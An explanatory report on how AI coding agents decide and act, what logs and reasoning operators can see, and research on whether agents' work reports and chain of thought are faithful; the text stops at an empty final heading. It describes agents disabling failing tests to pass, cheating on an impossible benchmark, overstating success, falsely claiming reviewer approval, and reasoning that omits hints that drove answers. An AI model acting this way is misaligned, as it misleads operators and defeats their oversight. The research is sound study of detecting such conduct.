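# Understanding and predicting the decisions of AI coding agents

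## How a coding agent acts and what its operator can see

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. It proposes an action, receives the result and decides what to do next. It can read files, run commands, edit code and run tests, often for long stretches without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The operator of an agent is the person or team that gives it a task and is responsible for what it does.

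In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. The figure is Google's own and does not separate agents from simpler tools such as autocompletion. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites it and describes how the shift affects code review. A reviewer can ask a human colleague months later why a change was necessary, but cannot ask an agent whose session has ended. An operator who wants to know why an agent did something, or whether it will do it again, has to work from the records of the run and from further runs.

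### The loop

A run starts with a task, such as "make the failing test suite pass". The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the task with a system prompt containing standing instructions, any instruction files in the project, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. The model works only from this combined text, called the context, and what it learned in training.

The model then writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The output may include a chain of thought, which is text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts, and a message to the operator. It may also include a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to read a file, run a command or make an edit. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When the model replies without a tool call, the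 run usually ends, and that last message is the work report, the agent's own account of what it did. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as deciding and the harness as acting. In its experiments on small programming tasks, the median run took 8 tool calls with one model and 16 with another, and the longest run took 144.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop as a state machine. In round r the agent has a state Sᵣ made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment (files, databases, the clock). One round then runs

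Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

where Yᵣ is the text the model produces, Aᵣ the action the harness reads out of that text, Oᵣ the result that comes back, and Sᵣ₊₁ the updated state. The step from Sᵣ to Yᵣ usually involves chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a procedure called the decoder draws one. If someone fixed the random numbers along with the weights, the context and the computing environment, the same state would always give the same output.

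### What shapes a decision

The notation helps to keep apart several things that an operator might blame for a bad action.

The identity of the model running a coding agent can be less certain than it looks. Anthropic's *settings reference* for Claude Code describes a list of backup models. When the main model is overloaded, the harness shows a notice and switches to the next model on the list for the rest of the turn. A single transcript, the full record of a run, can therefore contain decisions by two different models. The log format that Kainan and Hershman propose has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, but both are optional.

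The model receives instructions from the vendor, the operator's organisation and the project. Codex reads project instructions from AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a maximum number of bytes that it will read from that file. A rule near the end of a long file may therefore never enter the context. An operator who asks why the agent ignored a rule should check whether the rule was loaded before looking for a cause in the model.

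The harness also selects and trims what the model sees. Codex limits how much of each tool result it keeps in the history, and compacts the history when it passes a threshold. It can also carry over memories from earlier sessions, though that feature is off by default. Earlier tool results, such as an error message or a comment in a source file, stay in the context and can affect every later decision until the harness trims them. Sampling is random, so the same context can produce a different tool call the next time.

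### The records and who can read them

A run can leave five kinds of record. In the stated plan, the agent tells the operator what it is about to do, at the start or in short notes between tool calls. The chain of thought is the text the model writes while working out what to do. The tool-call log lists each action with its arguments and result. The code changes are the difference between the project before and after the run, which programmers usually save as a commit. The agent writes the work report at the end of the run.

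The harness writes the tool-call log, and anyone can compute the code changes by comparing files, so both are observations. The model writes the plan, the chain of thought and the work report, so these are claims, which may well be true but need checking against other evidence.

The commit is the record that survives longest, but Kainan and Hershman point out that it shows what changed without naming the session, model or tools that produced the change. They propose a signed statement that links each commit to its session logs. (Both work for JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, and they describe a design without reporting on its use.) They expect a modern harness to log the prompts, tool calls, replies and chain of thought. For most commercial models, the harness cannot log the chain of thought because the vendor never sends it the text.

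Access to a model's internals depends mainly on who runs it. The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

| Record | User of a closed model | User of an open-weight model | Developer of the model |
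|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan, progress notes | Yes, sometimes only in summary | Yes | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Chain of thought | A summary at most, often nothing by default | Full text | Full text, if it hosts the model |
| Tool-call log | Yes, from the harness | Yes, from the harness | The calls and results that pass through its servers |
| Code changes | Yes | Yes | Only what appears in the context |
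| Work report | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Activations | No | Yes, when running the model on hardware they control | Yes, for any run on its own machines |

An operator who rents an open-weight model through another company's servers usually can't see its activations, just as a user of a closed model can't. Developers' access is also limited. Contracts restrict what a vendor may keep, and a developer can't see a run on someone else's hardware unless the operator shares the transcript.

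### What the products show, summarise and hide

Vendors used to show more of their models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the rest.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, in the November 2026 version of its developer documentation, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers who request reasoning get a summary written by a different model. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. The response includes the full reasoning in encrypted form so that the model can continue from it after a tool call, and Anthropic charges the customer for all of it. On several recent models, the API may refuse requests to write out the internal reasoning in the ordinary reply,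 under a category named "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent misuse and that the summaries preserve the key ideas. Operators cannot check whether the summaries do this because they cannot read the full reasoning.

Several of the same models can also write progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls on what the model has found and what it will do next. Anthropic says these updates, unlike reasoning, are written for the person watching. The operator receives only a summary of each update, and under most settings has to turn summaries on. When a developer turns on summaries for everything, the output doesn't mark which blocks are updates and which are summarized reasoning. The models also write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, when an operator would most want them.

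In Claude Code, thinking is on by default, and users of the newest models cannot turn it off. However, the setting that shows thinking summaries is off by default, and users see a collapsed stub instead, according to *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the product's documentation. *Claude Code Configuration*, a page on a personal website, dates this change to version 2.1.69. It also warns that while the summaries are hidden, the transcripts saved on disk contain no thinking text, so an analysis tool may wrongly show that the model has begun to think less. The share of real sessions with visible reasoning therefore depends on display settings as well as on the model.

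OpenAI has a similar policy. Its API reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but does not show the tokens themselves. It returns a summary only on request, and some developers must first verify their organisation to get one. Codex users can choose how detailed the summaries are or hide reasoning entirely. One Codex setting shows raw reasoning, but only "when the active model emits it". OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models emit it, but its hosted models do not. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass the text on. Codex can also save transcripts to disk, though an operator may turn this off or lose the oldest entries by capping the file size.

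Some users have objected to seeing only a summary of the agent's reasoning. In June 2026, 0o_MrPatrick_o0 described in *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking* how they opened the session logs on disk and found a 600-character signature with no reasoning beside it. The discussion of 0o_MrPatrick_o0's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, ran to 145 comments. One commenter, irthomasthomas, rejected all models with hidden reasoning as a security risk, because an attacker could slip instructions into the material an agent reads, the hidden reasoning could follow them, and the summary could leave that out. The commenter was wrong to claim that every American model hides its reasoning, as gpt-oss shows. The security worry is reasonable, but any tool call that the operator's own harness carries out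 can still appear in the harness's log. The operator could then find out what the agent did, but would have no warning beforehand and no record of why.

Even the summaries do not always arrive. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 complained that concise summaries had stopped arriving for GPT-5.2 after working for weeks. In an older thread there, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply giving the company's internal position said that missing summaries were known and expected for the o3 model, particularly when a request includes tools. Coding agents' requests nearly always include tools.

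### What it did, why it did it, what it will do

Suppose an operator tells an agent to make a failing test suite pass. One check fails because it expects a 10% discount on large orders and the program charges full price. The agent reads the test file and the pricing code, comments out the failing check so that the test runner skips it, reruns the suite, and reports that all tests pass.

The operator can easily establish what the agent did, because the log shows the edit and the code changes show the comment mark, even if the work report leaves them out. None of these records shows why the agent did it. Bobadilla and colleagues use nearly the same case, a one-line command that comments out a line of a test file. They observe that the agent could be running the command as an experiment or to switch off a check it was unable to satisfy.

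Their remedy is a harness that blocks each shell command until the model declares which of seven kinds of act it is and gives a reason. The harness then compares the declared kind with what happened to the files. They tried it on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open-weight models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49 of them, 16 times by altering the tests and 33 times by tailoring code to the faulty test. In 44 of the 49, the model disclosed the cheat in its stated reason. The harness's comparison with the files caught 3 runs, all among those 44.

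That result is good evidence of what an agent did, but weaker evidence of why. The two human raters judged whether a reason mentioned the cheat, and nobody tested whether the stated reason had produced the action. In three of the five undisclosed cases, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described a problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The tests in this benchmark are faulty, so that sentence may be true. An agent could write it whether it had honestly judged the check to be wrong or would have disabled any check in its way.

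Telling those two agents apart requires a definition of cause. Under the usual counterfactual definition, something caused an action if the agent would not have taken the action had that thing been different and all else the same. Because agents behave partly at random, the definition needs probabilities. Let P(A | S) be the probability that the agent takes action A in state S, and let S′ be the same state with one thing changed. That thing contributed to A to the extent that P(A | S) is higher than P(A | S′). For example, if the agent disables the check in 18 of 20 runs with a certain line in the instruction file, and in 2 of 20 runs without it, the line accounts for most of the behaviour.

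The definition compares the input with a particular alternative, so the answer can depend on which alternative is chosen. If two influences are each enough to produce the action, removing either one alone changes nothing, and neither appears to have had an effect. Because the definition describes a tendency across runs, it can leave open what decided the outcome of the one run that did the damage. An operator also cannot delete a judgement from inside a closed model as they could a line from a file, so to test for a judgement they have to change the facts on which it would rest.

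Three explanations seem plausible for why the agent commented out the check. The agent may have judged that the check was left over from a discount the shop no longer offers. It may have been disposed to do whatever makes the test suite pass. Or an instruction file may have suggested the edit, with a line such as "disable broken tests so they don't block the build". All three fit the log, the code changes and the work report equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent would do if something in the input changed.

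| Change to the input | It judged the check obsolete | It wanted a pass | An instruction file suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current specification in the project confirms the discount | Repairs the pricing code | Comments out the check | Comments out the check |
| The task says a failing suite is acceptable if the report explains the failure | Comments out the check | Leaves the check and explains the failure | Comments out the check |
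| The operator deletes the line about broken tests | Comments out the check | Comments out the check | Repairs the pricing code |

The table separates reasons that can combine in a real agent. For example, an instruction to disable broken tests may affect only an agent already inclined to take shortcuts. Operators still need to identify the right reason, because the problem will recur if they choose the wrong fix. An operator who believes the first reason will update the documentation, one who believes the second will lock the test files, and one who believes the third will edit the instruction file.

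Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model would do if the input were different. A researcher gives readers the explanation and some altered inputs, collects their predictions, runs the model on those inputs and counts the matches. The count means little without a comparison group that makes the same predictions without the explanation. An explanation that raises the number of correct predictions from 12 of 20 to 17 has helped readers, while one that leaves it at 12 has added nothing, however convincing it sounds. "I fixed the test suite" fails this test because it fits every cell of the table.

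An explanation can pass the test without naming the true cause. Suppose the instruction line appears only in old projects, which also have many obsolete checks. If the obsolete checks are the real cause, a reader who blames the line will still predict well until somebody deletes it. Faithfulness is the match between a stated reason and what caused the behaviour, and measuring it requires inputs in which the possible causes appear separately. An operator can also predict behaviour without any explanation. After watching an agent disable checks in 30 of 100 similar projects, the operator can estimate about a 30% chance that it will do so in the next one, without knowing why.

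The user of a closed model gets no activations and at most a summary of the reasoning, but can still change the input and run the agent again from the start. Editing an earlier step of a saved run is harder. According to OpenAI's documentation, if a user rewrites an earlier tool result on GPT-6.2 or a later model, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. On Anthropic's newest models, a similar edit can make the API reject the request. An operator therefore cannot change one line of the instruction file the agent read at the start of a finished run and see what the agent would have done at step 40 with its earlier reasoning intact.

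## What agents' reports leave out or get wrong in real coding sessions

Many operators accept or reject an agent's work after reading little more than its work report, so it matters how well that report matches the log. Researchers can check this because some developers publish their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each agent session and links it to the resulting commit. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed an early release of this collection, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from 205 repositories. Claude Code produced 82.9% of those sessions. By September 2026 the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and Claude Code's share had fallen to 68.8%.

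SWE-chat covers developers who tried a new logging tool and were willing to publish the results, so it isn't a random sample of coding work. About 16% of the sessions in the September release come from Entire.io's own repository. If a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, the session never enters the collection, so the worst failures are probably under-represented. The records also contain very little reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found chain-of-thought text in only 11.5% of sessions, with a median length of 40 characters per entry, which suggests the harness had received summaries of the reasoning.

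### Scoring a report against the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the stated plan, the tool-call log and the work report. To make the three comparable, they translated each into a sequence of actions labeled READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and helper agents) or OTHER. A script labeled the tool calls. A language model extracted each intended action from the plan and each claim from the report, and a script then labeled these based on their wording.

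Call the plan P, the log L and the report R, and let |P| be the number of steps in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The first score is

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

which is the share of the plan that did not happen in the planned order. Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

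Omission = 1 − M / |L|

where M is the number of log entries that at least one claim refers to. Each claim can match one log entry at most. The last score is

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

which is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log, and negative when it resembles the log more. The name refers to a report that smooths over a departure from the plan.

Suppose the agent with the failing discount check leaves these records:

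| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the pricing code, correct the discount, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | Read the pricing code; run the tests, one fails; read the test file; read the changelog; comment out the failing check | READ, EXECUTE, READ, READ, WRITE |
| Report | "I fixed the discount problem. All tests pass." | WRITE, EXECUTE |

The longest sequence of steps that the plan and the log share is READ then WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The report's claim of a fix matches the edit, but no test run followed the edit, so the report accounts for one of the five actions and omission is 0.8. Both steps in the report appear in order in the plan, but the log has no EXECUTE after its WRITE. The report therefore matches the planned run more closely than the actual one, and repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

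If the agent had rerun the tests after commenting out the check, the divergence and repair scores would both be zero. The agent planned to correct the pricing code but disabled a test instead, and both are file edits that count as WRITE. The scores are based on the kind and order of actions, so they can miss departures from the plan that an operator would want to know about.

Across 5,115 real sessions, agents' reports left out an average of 90.6% of their actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, which is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. They gave a model just the report, asked it to list the actions the report implied, and compared its count of each action type with the log's. The mean F1 score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match and both wrong and missing actions lower the score.

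Agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps on average. The median repair score, which measures how much a report favours the plan over the log, was zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents diverged further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to track the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to look more like the plan than the log when agents had largely abandoned it.

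Part of that correlation may arise because both scores use the log. The scripts labelled log entries by tool name and command, but labelled the plan and report by their wording. If a script labelled an edit made through a shell command as EXECUTE, for example, the log would look less like both the plan and the report, and both scores would rise. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but that would not correct for this kind of labelling error.

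### Does a short report hide anything important?

The omission score of 0.906 is less bad than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim counts as at most one action, even "I updated all twelve route files." A report that makes four claims about 59 actions therefore has an omission score of at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, however well the agent wrote it. The recoverability result also mostly reflects report length. A reader who lists four actions, all of them correct, scores only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13.

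A good summary is short, and operators can understand a run without hearing about every file read and text search, which together make up over a fifth of all tool calls in the September release of SWE-chat. The omission score gives the same weight to opening a file as to deleting a directory, so it cannot settle whether reports leave out important things. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes, but gave no separate omission rate for them. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference too small for omission to serve as a warning.

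Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to the operator's problem by testing what a reader can learn from the reports. Their agents worked on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects with hidden tests that check the fix. In each run, the agent investigated, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risk. After each of these four stages, a model picked out facts from the full record, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks, and wrote questions about them. The same model then answered the questions from different sets of material. There were 4,799 valid questions.

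| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| Reader with the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Reader with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Reader with the full record, including reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent, questioned in a copy of its session | 93.6% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is about 41 points. It was still 35 points at the end of 30 runs whose fix passed the hidden tests, so failed runs alone do not explain it.

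These questions could be about trivia too, so Xu and colleagues had two models rate whether the answers would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models rated relevant, readers scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. This 36-point gap is nearly as large as the overall one. If the models' ratings are accurate, routine detail explains little of what the reports leave out. This conclusion is provisional because no human supervisor rated the questions.

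One of the missing facts would plainly have mattered. An agent working on the Django web framework noticed that, with certain custom user models, its fix could cause a server error instead of a normal logout when someone changed a password and then returned on another device. The agent's progress reports did not convey this risk, and a reader who had only the reports could not answer the question about it.

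More often, the report mentioned the subject but gave too little detail. Two human annotators put 55% and 59% of the missing information in this category. In another Django run, the report mentioned a test with a fake database program but not that the agent had written two test scripts, or what each did. Adding only a mention of a missing fact to a report did not help readers, but adding the supporting evidence did. Length was only part of the problem, since readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on a subset of the material when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length.

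The design favours the full record because the questions were drawn from it. One model also did most of the question writing, answering and grading. However, when DeepSeek models repeated every measurement step on the same runs with their own questions, the gap was 39.8 points. The 37 tasks were not randomly selected and under-represent hard bugs.

The agent's own score of 93.6% suggests that operators could learn a lot by asking follow-up questions before they close a session, but they would need to know what to ask. The questions in this experiment came from a model that had already read the full record, whereas an operator who has never heard of a risk with custom user models is unlikely to ask about one.

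### Claims that the records do not support

A report can also be wrong about what it does mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often this happens by checking each claim against the log. Where simple matching rules could not decide whether the log supported a claim, they had a language model decide. This method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

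The model failed the hand check, agreeing with the human on only 56% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model was mostly too lenient, accepting 37 claims that the human rejected and rejecting 7 that the human accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore describe the 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. They cannot get a better estimate from the hand-judged claims, because they chose those claims to cover each type of verdict, not to represent all claims. The omission figure still holds, because a typical report makes so few claims that even wrong matches can hardly change it.

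In one case, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run a test. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen SWE-chat session, with the conversation and tool records that came before. One researcher annotated the claims and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim about the work as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond what the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The study did not test whether agents' stated reasons for their actions were faithful, which depends on what caused the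 actions.

A single wrong number was enough to count an otherwise accurate report among the 162. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce searched 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own coding work for two kinds of misbehaviour, overselling success and evading monitoring. It found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions, including some where agents falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. The two results are compatible because the 2% covers only severe cases, and an operator could reasonably expect small overstatements often and serious deception seldom. Yang and colleagues did not count claims that the records left unresolved, so the true share of reports with a bad claim may be higher than 37%.

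To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed |
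| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio function for a silent player without any test that isolated the function |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy when the health check had covered an older version |

In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The agent that reported "Done", for example, had first merged the changes and passed 225 tests. An operator who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong. The shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, and the mix may be different for mistakes that are hard to spot.

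Correcting these claims took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The recorded time excludes time the user spent reading or thinking between messages, so it does not measure human effort. Some of the work would have been necessary anyway, since in the "Done" case, for example, someone still had to get the changes to the right repository. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions.

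Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker, FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the records, guided by the four categories. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
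|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The researchers' own annotations served as the answer key, so a false claim that the annotators overlooked does not count as a miss. Some of the false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. In one case, an agent said that an install command had created a file, which such commands normally do, and the detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. Still, the detector needs only the report, the conversation and the tool records, which users of closed models can obtain. Even the one-sentence request caught three in five of the bad claims.

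### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem through developers' complaints. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from coding agents. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed almost half of them as poorly supported. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and considered 93% genuine.

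Inaccurate self-reporting, such as claiming success too early, appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Violations of an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. These are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how many reports are false and are not comparable with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. They exclude false reports that no developer noticed or that a developer fixed without comment.

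Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but the share of those problems that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. When Tang and colleagues analyzed agents inside a code editor and agents on the command line separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of problems on the command line (26.66%) than in the editor (20.36%), and the command-line sessions come mostly from the later months, so the shift toward command-line sessions could explain part of the rise.

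Agents rarely corrected themselves. In the 1,504 episodes with a resolution visible in the log, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. Most episodes have no visible resolution, because developers tend to move on without confirming that something now works.

When one session in a repository contained a problem, the next session did too in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% when the first had gone smoothly. An operator could use past problems to decide which projects need closer review. The pattern doesn't show that the agent causes the repeated problems, since a confusing codebase or a demanding developer would produce the same result.

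### Shared data and missing reasons

These studies share much of their data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use only SWE-chat, as do Yang and colleagues. Transluce also draws on it, and it supplies over a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' analysis. To find admitted errors, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations. If Entire.io's early users have unusual habits, or Claude Code has an unusual style of reporting, that could affect all of these results.

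Xu and colleagues carried out separate runs and found gaps of 39 to 49 points in three different harnesses, so missing information is the better supported of the two problems. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, provides a little independent evidence of false claims. In the paper's 32 reviews of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model acting as judge flagged 7 for unreliable checking or reporting, including reports of passing tests when the log recorded failed checks.

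All of this work compares what an agent wrote with what it did, and logs don't show why the agent did it. Even an accurate report, such as "I commented out the failing check" in the discount example, may not give the reason. Tang and colleagues tried to identify the cause of every episode with a model, which labelled the cause as impossible to determine from the log for 27% of episodes and for 48% of the cases of inaccurate self-reporting. The most common cause it assigned was a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, which nearly restates what happened. Its labels for cause matched the experts' on 72% of a sample, and the experts had at first agreed with each other on only 65%.

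## Experiments on whether written reasoning reveals the cause of an action

A transcript that includes the chain of thought may show why an agent acted, which logs and work reports don't, because the agent writes out reasons before it acts. In the discount example, it might write, "The changelog retired the bulk discount, so this check is out of date." That sentence is evidence of the cause only if the agent would have written something else had the cause been different. Researchers test this by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

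### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. If a model switches to the hinted option on 40 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, its faithfulness score is 25%. The other 160 questions don't count, since nothing shows that the hint affected them. A model that answers partly at random will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, so some versions of the score correct for this.

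Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, using six kinds of hint that ranged from a user's opinion to leaked grading code. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

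Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the share was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an earlier answer attributed to the model. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this wide suggests that an operator who reads only the final answer will miss influences mentioned in the reasoning.

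*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* is a larger replication covering 30 models. A person designed the experiments, and an automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. Anthropic had written in safety reports that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, which would leave the test with nothing to measure. In the replication, all 30 models still followed hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them. For those models and the newest Claude models, the judge could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions of the hints.

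The replication also exposed two weaknesses in the method. The first is that results depend on the judge, the model that decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. On the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as far more faithful than Claude 3 Opus did, and only the older judge came close to the 2025 figure. Young found a spread of 12.9 percentage points among three ways of classifying the same cases. A ten-point difference between two studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in faithfulness.

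The other weakness is that a model may switch to the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Models appeared less faithful when the hint was correct than when it was wrong, by a median of 34 points. But a model that fails a question once may solve it on the next attempt without using the hint, and then leaving the hint out of its reasoning isn't unfaithful. When the replication excluded the roughly 41% of questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points, so some of the apparent unfaithfulness was ordinary variation between runs.

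### Cues that arrive through a tool

Much of what influences a coding agent reaches it in tool results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if information arrives in a tool result or in the user's message. They gave 15 open-weight models questions people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The same text appeared in the user's message in some versions and in a tool result in others. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

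A passing mention of the evidence didn't count as disclosure. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer. Gema and colleagues measured how often answers followed the cue (the cue-following rate, CFR), how often the reasoning behind those answers stated the decision (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR), and how often a model followed the cue without stating it (the unverbalized adoption rate, UAR):

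UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of those 50, then CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.4 and UAR is 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. Their unverbalized adoption rates were 0.03 to 0.21 higher, or 3 to 21 more unacknowledged cases per 100 runs. Models also stated the decision less often with raw material than with summaries, even when models had rated the two as about equally clear.

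Instructions did not reliably help. A system prompt asking the model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unacknowledged use of cues in the user's message increased. Telling the model that a monitoring system would review its reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07 on any model.

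The experiment is closer to a coding agent's situation than a quiz with a hint, but it still differs substantially. The researchers wrote the tool call and had the model continue from the result, so the model never chose an action. The questions were about opinions and advice, and a model judged what counted as a stated decision. If the pattern holds for code, an agent that disables the discount check because of a line in a contributor guide it opened would be less likely to say that the line influenced it than an agent that read the same line in the operator's prompt.

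### Does the reasoning affect the action?

The reasoning could correctly mention a cause of an action without helping to produce the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this by combining the prompt from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action that had originally followed the prompt. Even the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to have this effect.

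*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's activations could detect a decision to use a tool before the model had written any visible reasoning. Some of that reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model had already made.

The two findings are compatible. A model may start with a leaning and write reasoning that agrees with it, and that reasoning may then determine the action. In a normal run the leaning and the reasoning rarely conflict, so an operator can't separate their effects by reading the reasoning. The sentence about the retired discount could have helped lead the agent to disable the check and still omit whatever made the agent look for a reason to disable it.

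### Informative without being complete

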